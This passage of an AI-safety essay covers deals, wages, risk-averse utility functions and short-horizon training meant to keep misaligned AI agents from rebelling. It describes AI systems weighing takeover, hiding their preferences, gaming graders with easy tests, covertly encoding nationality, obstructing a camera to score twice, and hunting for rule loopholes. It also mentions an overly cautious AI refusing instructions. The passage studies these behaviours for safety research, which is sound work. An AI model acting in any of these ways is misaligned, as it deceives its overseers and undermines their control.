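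These changes work best for rules that protect customers or raise money. But overseers often most need to limit an agent's resources, because an agent with enough money and computing power may become impossible to stop. A flat levy that doesn't slow the agent's growth won't prevent that. A temporary limit may be enough if the overseers only need time to finish their tests. If it would never be safe to let the agent hold $10 million, they need a permanent ceiling, and a very patient agent loses the most under that kind of limit.

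### Paying the agent to accept a restriction

A constant payment makes up for an additive loss. If the refund rule costs the shop $4 a week, $4 a week covers it at every level of patience.

Compounding losses are much harder to make up for. To offset rule B with a constant amount, the developer would have to give an agent with linear value 0.98 units per step at γ = 0.99 and 199 units per step at γ = 0.995. At γ = 0.996, no constant amount is enough. The developer could instead give the agent the growing difference between what it has and what it would have had without the rule, which is 0.65 units after 100 steps, 11 after 500 and 146 after 1,000. But the agent would then receive everything that the rule was meant to withhold.

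Even a small payment can compound if the agent can invest it. At a 10% return, $1,000 a year grows to about $1.2 million in fifty years, which is as much capital as the shop accumulates under the reinvestment rule. A developer could avoid this by paying in a form that can't fund growth, such as donations to a cause the agent favours, but it is hard to know what the agent favours. Forethought suggests paying in money or computing power, because they are useful for most goals, and recommends that people vet how the agent spends them.

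A wage can also deter violations if the agent loses it when caught. The wage is worth more to a patient agent, since its total value is the amount per step times the effective horizon. If breaking a rule brings in $1,000 once and the chance of being caught is 10%, a wage of $1 per step deters any agent with a horizon above 10,000 steps. This deterrent works only against gains that don't keep growing.

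### An agent that soon has enough

Payments could stay small if extra resources quickly stopped mattering to the agent, which is the idea behind Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs*. The report considers a misaligned AI (one with goals its developers did not intend) that can either cooperate with people for pay or rebel and try to take over the universe.

If the AI values resources linearly and has a 50% chance of success, it will cooperate only for more than half the universe. Offering that much would defeat the purpose, since the AI could use those resources to seize the rest. The AI might also doubt that people will keep their promise. If it thinks there is only a 51% chance that they will, they would have to offer it 98% of the universe.

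Forethought therefore proposes training AI systems to approximate this value function:

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw).

Here w is the AI's wealth in dollars, including the present value of its future pay, and α sets how quickly extra money loses its worth. The value of this wealth starts at 0 and never reaches 1. In Forethought's example, α = 0.01, so each additional $69 halves the gap to 1. At that rate, $100 is worth 0.63, $200 is worth 0.86 and $1,000 is worth 0.99995.

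Now take the same choice. Rebelling gives a 50% chance of a value just below 1, and otherwise nothing, so it is worth 0.5. Cooperating for a payment x gives a 51% chance of u(x), so the AI cooperates if

0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5.

This holds for any payment of at least $394. The AI prefers a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of everything.

More generally, if q is the chance that people pay and p is the chance that a rebellion succeeds, the payment must exceed ln[q/(q − p)]/α. The table compares this minimum with the payment an AI with linear value would demand.

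| Chance of being paid | Chance that rebellion succeeds | Payment needed at α = 0.01 | Share of the universe needed with linear value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 50% | $394 | 98% |
| 60% | 50% | $180 | 83% |
| 90% | 50% | $82 | 56% |
| 99% | 90% | $240 | 91% |
| 99% | 98% | $460 | 99% |
| 99% | 99% | No payment is enough | 100% |

For an AI that discounts future pay by 10% a year, $394 today is worth about 10 cents a day forever. Forethought calculates that this is roughly 0.1% of what customers pay for the output of a frontier model. It recommends paying much more, partly as a margin for error and partly because AI systems may have moral claims.

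Patience makes this agent cheaper to employ. If it discounted by 1% a year instead of 10%, a wage of about 1 cent a day would be enough, because it would give more weight to distant wages while still valuing the whole universe at no more than 1. Limits on growth also matter little to it. Once it can count on $1,000, a permanent ban on further growth reduces its value by less than 0.005%.

### Why such an agent avoids risky investment

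Forethought thinks an AI that receives a wage is unlikely to gradually become powerful by saving it, because the AI would be extremely reluctant to make risky investments. At any level of wealth, whether $500 or $5 million, losing $69 would double its distance from the maximum value, so it would refuse a coin flip between losing $70 and winning the universe.

This feature, called constant absolute risk aversion, distinguishes the function from the family discussed earlier. Agents in that family with σ above 1 also have an upper limit on value, but they take larger risks as they get richer.

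If shares return 5% a year more than a safe deposit, with a standard deviation of 20%, then by a standard approximation this agent should hold 0.05/(0.01 × 0.2²) = $125 of them. That earns it an extra $6.25 a year on average, however wealthy it is, which makes its gain from risky investment additive. Safe returns would still compound, so it would be unwise to let such an agent build up a large fortune.

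Forethought argues that an agent that wants so little can still be useful, because it would be cautious only about its own resources. Hedge fund traders are also cautious with their own money, but funds design bonuses that encourage them to take more risk with the fund's money. Small payments could also get honest work out of a misaligned AI. If doing a safety task properly would lower its chance of a successful rebellion from 50% to 49%, an AI that values resources linearly would want almost 2% of the universe in return, while the example AI would want $1.99.

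### Where the proposal could fail

The last row of the table shows the most serious limit, which Forethought acknowledges. If an AI is at least as sure of winning as it is of being paid, no wage will stop it from rebelling. Forethought hopes that people can make deals with earlier, less powerful systems and use their work to align later ones.

A misaligned AI with linear value might rebel early and fail, which would at least give people a clear warning, while a cautious one might wait until it was almost certain to win. Forethought would try to avoid this by paying the AI to reveal its real goals, but a very cautious AI might not trust the offer.

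An AI can also be too risk-averse. With α above about 0.07, seven times the example value, it would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than cooperate for a 51% chance of $394. There is much more room to lower α. At 0.000001, the AI is almost risk-neutral about bets of $1,000, and the required payment is $3.94 million, or roughly $1,000 a day. Forethought argues that this could still be affordable for a system capable enough to threaten a takeover.

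The function also falls steeply below zero. An agent with no money would turn down a gamble with a 99% chance of winning the universe and a 1% chance of a $500 debt. A developer should therefore punish this agent by withholding pay, never by putting it into debt. For the same reason, Forethought warns against giving this kind of caution to an AI that aims to maximise human welfare. The AI might refuse any instruction that slightly raised the chance of a terrible outcome, or take drastic steps to prevent one.

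The hardest question is whether an agent that learned caution in training would stay cautious when it had a real chance to take over the world. Developers can't safely train it on that choice. Forethought suggests training on prizes below $1,000 and testing on prizes up to $100,000, which is still far less than an agent could gain by taking over the world.

Current models don't have constant risk aversion. The answers Mikaelson and colleagues collected from Claude Opus 5 imply an α of about 0.04 for gambles worth $10 and 0.00000013 for gambles worth $10 million. With the second value of α, the $394 payment becomes about $31 million.

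### Attempts to train it

In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (2026), Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on gambles with prizes of up to $100 and then offered it imaginary gambles for astronomical sums. Before training, it chose the safe option, labelled "Cooperate", about 2% of the time. Training on worked examples raised this to around 70%, and two other methods raised it to 52% and 39%.

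That is a large effect over 98 orders of magnitude, but Zhang and colleagues say it isn't consistent enough for a reliable failsafe. If an AI had ten independent opportunities to rebel and cooperated 70% of the time, it would pass up all ten less than 3% of the time.

In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried describing a character instead of showing the model correct choices. They wrote short first-person descriptions of a risk-averse agent, with lines such as "I am risk-averse, not timid". They put a description in the prompt of one copy of a model and trained a second copy to respond the same way without it. The training covered open-ended situations but no menus of gambles with stated probabilities, which they kept for the test.

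The results depended heavily on the model. Two Gemma models learned the character almost completely, while two Qwen models improved much less on average. When the researchers changed the test's format, for example by replacing probabilities with words like "likely", the best version of each Qwen model made the right choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained directly on gambles. On the Gemma models, direct training did as well or better. The larger Gemma model also became too cautious and turned down good bets when the right choice was close.

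General ability barely changed, but all four models became more likely to prefer immediate rewards. This side effect could make the wage less effective. If an AI's effective horizon fell to ten days, it would need about $39 a day instead of 10 cents for its pay to be worth $394. The distant benefits of rebellion would also count for less, so the overall effect is uncertain. Dhoot and colleagues tested models with 9 to 31 billion parameters, and larger models may behave differently.

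### Satisfying cheap wants that an AI already has

Forethought proposes giving an AI wants that are easy to satisfy. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* suggests checking whether the AI already has some. For example, an AI might want a grader to give its work a high score. Developers can easily grant that, and refusing gives the AI a reason to deceive them. The essay compares this with hunger. Most people would steal if they had no other way to eat, so stable societies make sure that people can get food honestly.

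In the proposed method, developers first experiment to find a guaranteed reward that the AI values about as much as a 99% chance of whatever cheap thing it wants most. They then give it that reward for every task unless they catch it undermining their control. If the AI wants only cheap things and is 90% sure that the developers will keep giving it the reward, it should rebel only if its chance of success is above about 89%.

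The AI may not reveal what it wants, though. In the essay's rough version of the experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 mostly denied having such preferences. The denials may have been accurate, or the model may have hidden preferences that it thought developers would disapprove of.

A more serious problem is that an AI may also have ambitious motives. Redwood Research gives the example of an AI whose motives are 90% easy to satisfy and 10% ambitious. Once the easy ones are satisfied, the ambitious ones could determine what the AI does, although it would still risk losing its rewards if caught.

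It is also unclear how this would affect the AI's work. A satisfied AI may give up after its code fails a test for the tenth time. But it may also do more honest work on tasks that people can't easily check, such as safety research, because it no longer has to chase a high score. Developers can measure the first effect before release, but the second is harder to measure.

### Training with a short horizon

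An agent with γ = 0 cares only about its immediate reward, so it loses nothing from a limit on growth. On its own, it would be useless for tasks that take planning. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose having an overseer supply the foresight. They train the agent on the immediate reward for each action plus the overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The agent therefore gains nothing in training from a long plan that the overseer doesn't understand.

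In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program itself. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write very easy tests, which gave it high scores for bad code. Under the new method, it scored lower, but its programs did better on a separate set of good tests. In another experiment, a model summarised loan applications without mentioning the applicant's nationality, and then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning learned to convey the nationality through the tone of its summary, while the model trained with the new method did not.

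A third experiment varied the horizon directly. A simple agent earned a reward for pushing a block into a hole, and a camera ended the task once it saw a block go in. With a longer horizon, the agent was more likely to obstruct the camera with one block first so that it could score twice. An intermediate horizon can therefore be a reasonable compromise. Under rule B, an agent that counts only the next ten steps loses about 0.23 units, or 2%.

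The method makes an agent less useful. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that experts first took for a mistake and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer would not have approved it in advance, so an agent trained this way would probably never learn to play it. Farquhar and colleagues advise against using the method on current systems, where they think better monitoring is enough.

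It also can't prevent cheating that takes only one step, such as flattering a user. It fails if the overseer's judgement depends on the actual outcome, because the agent can then earn approval by influencing that outcome. And although it removes a reason for the agent to learn long-term schemes, the agent might still have long-term goals, perhaps from earlier training. Developers could then tell little about the agent's patience from the discount factor they use in training.

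### Loopholes and agents that look for them

All the calculations of loss assume that a restriction works as intended. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, explains why it may not. If an agent searches for the best plan and a rule forbids that plan, the agent tends to choose the most similar plan that the rule doesn't cover.

The essay describes a hypothetical AI whose goal is human happiness. It plans to give people heroin, so its programmers penalize that. It switches to cocaine, and they add a penalty for every listed drug. It then considers inventing a new drug, paying people to administer heroin, and running an advertising campaign for it. After each fix the AI appears to behave well, until it becomes capable enough to think of something else.

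Arbital's essay predicts this pattern when an agent chooses actions by their results, there are too many possible actions to list, and nobody can specify exactly what people value. Tax law has many loopholes, but a ban on the centre square in noughts and crosses has none, because anyone can check the other eight squares. In a comment on the essay, Paul Christiano largely agrees, but doubts that sensible designers would build a system that maximises a simple goal and then patch it with penalties.

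A small loss may mean that a restriction has left a loophole open. Suppose an agent's best plan is worth 100 to it, a loophole is worth 99 and the best acceptable plan is worth 60. If a rule forbids only the first plan, the agent can switch to the loophole and lose only 1, so the rule achieves almost nothing. A rule that blocked both would make the agent lose 40. Before taking a small loss as a good sign that the restriction works, a developer should check what the agent would do instead of the forbidden plan.

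The non-adversarial principle, mentioned in the first section, leads to a stronger conclusion. Designers should first aim for an AI that wants its off-switch to work, and only then think about how to guard the switch. They can still build barriers, just as engineers put a containment shell around a nuclear reactor even though they don't plan on the core melting. But if an AI is searching for a way past the barrier, the design has already failed, even if the search finds nothing.

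An agent that loses less by obeying has less reason to search for loopholes. If a search takes 1 unit of effort and has a 5% chance of finding a loophole worth 40, it is worth 2 on average, so the agent will search. If a milder rule or a payment reduces the possible gain to 10, the search is worth only 0.5 and the agent won't search. But a more capable successor that needs only 0.1 units of effort to search will start looking again.
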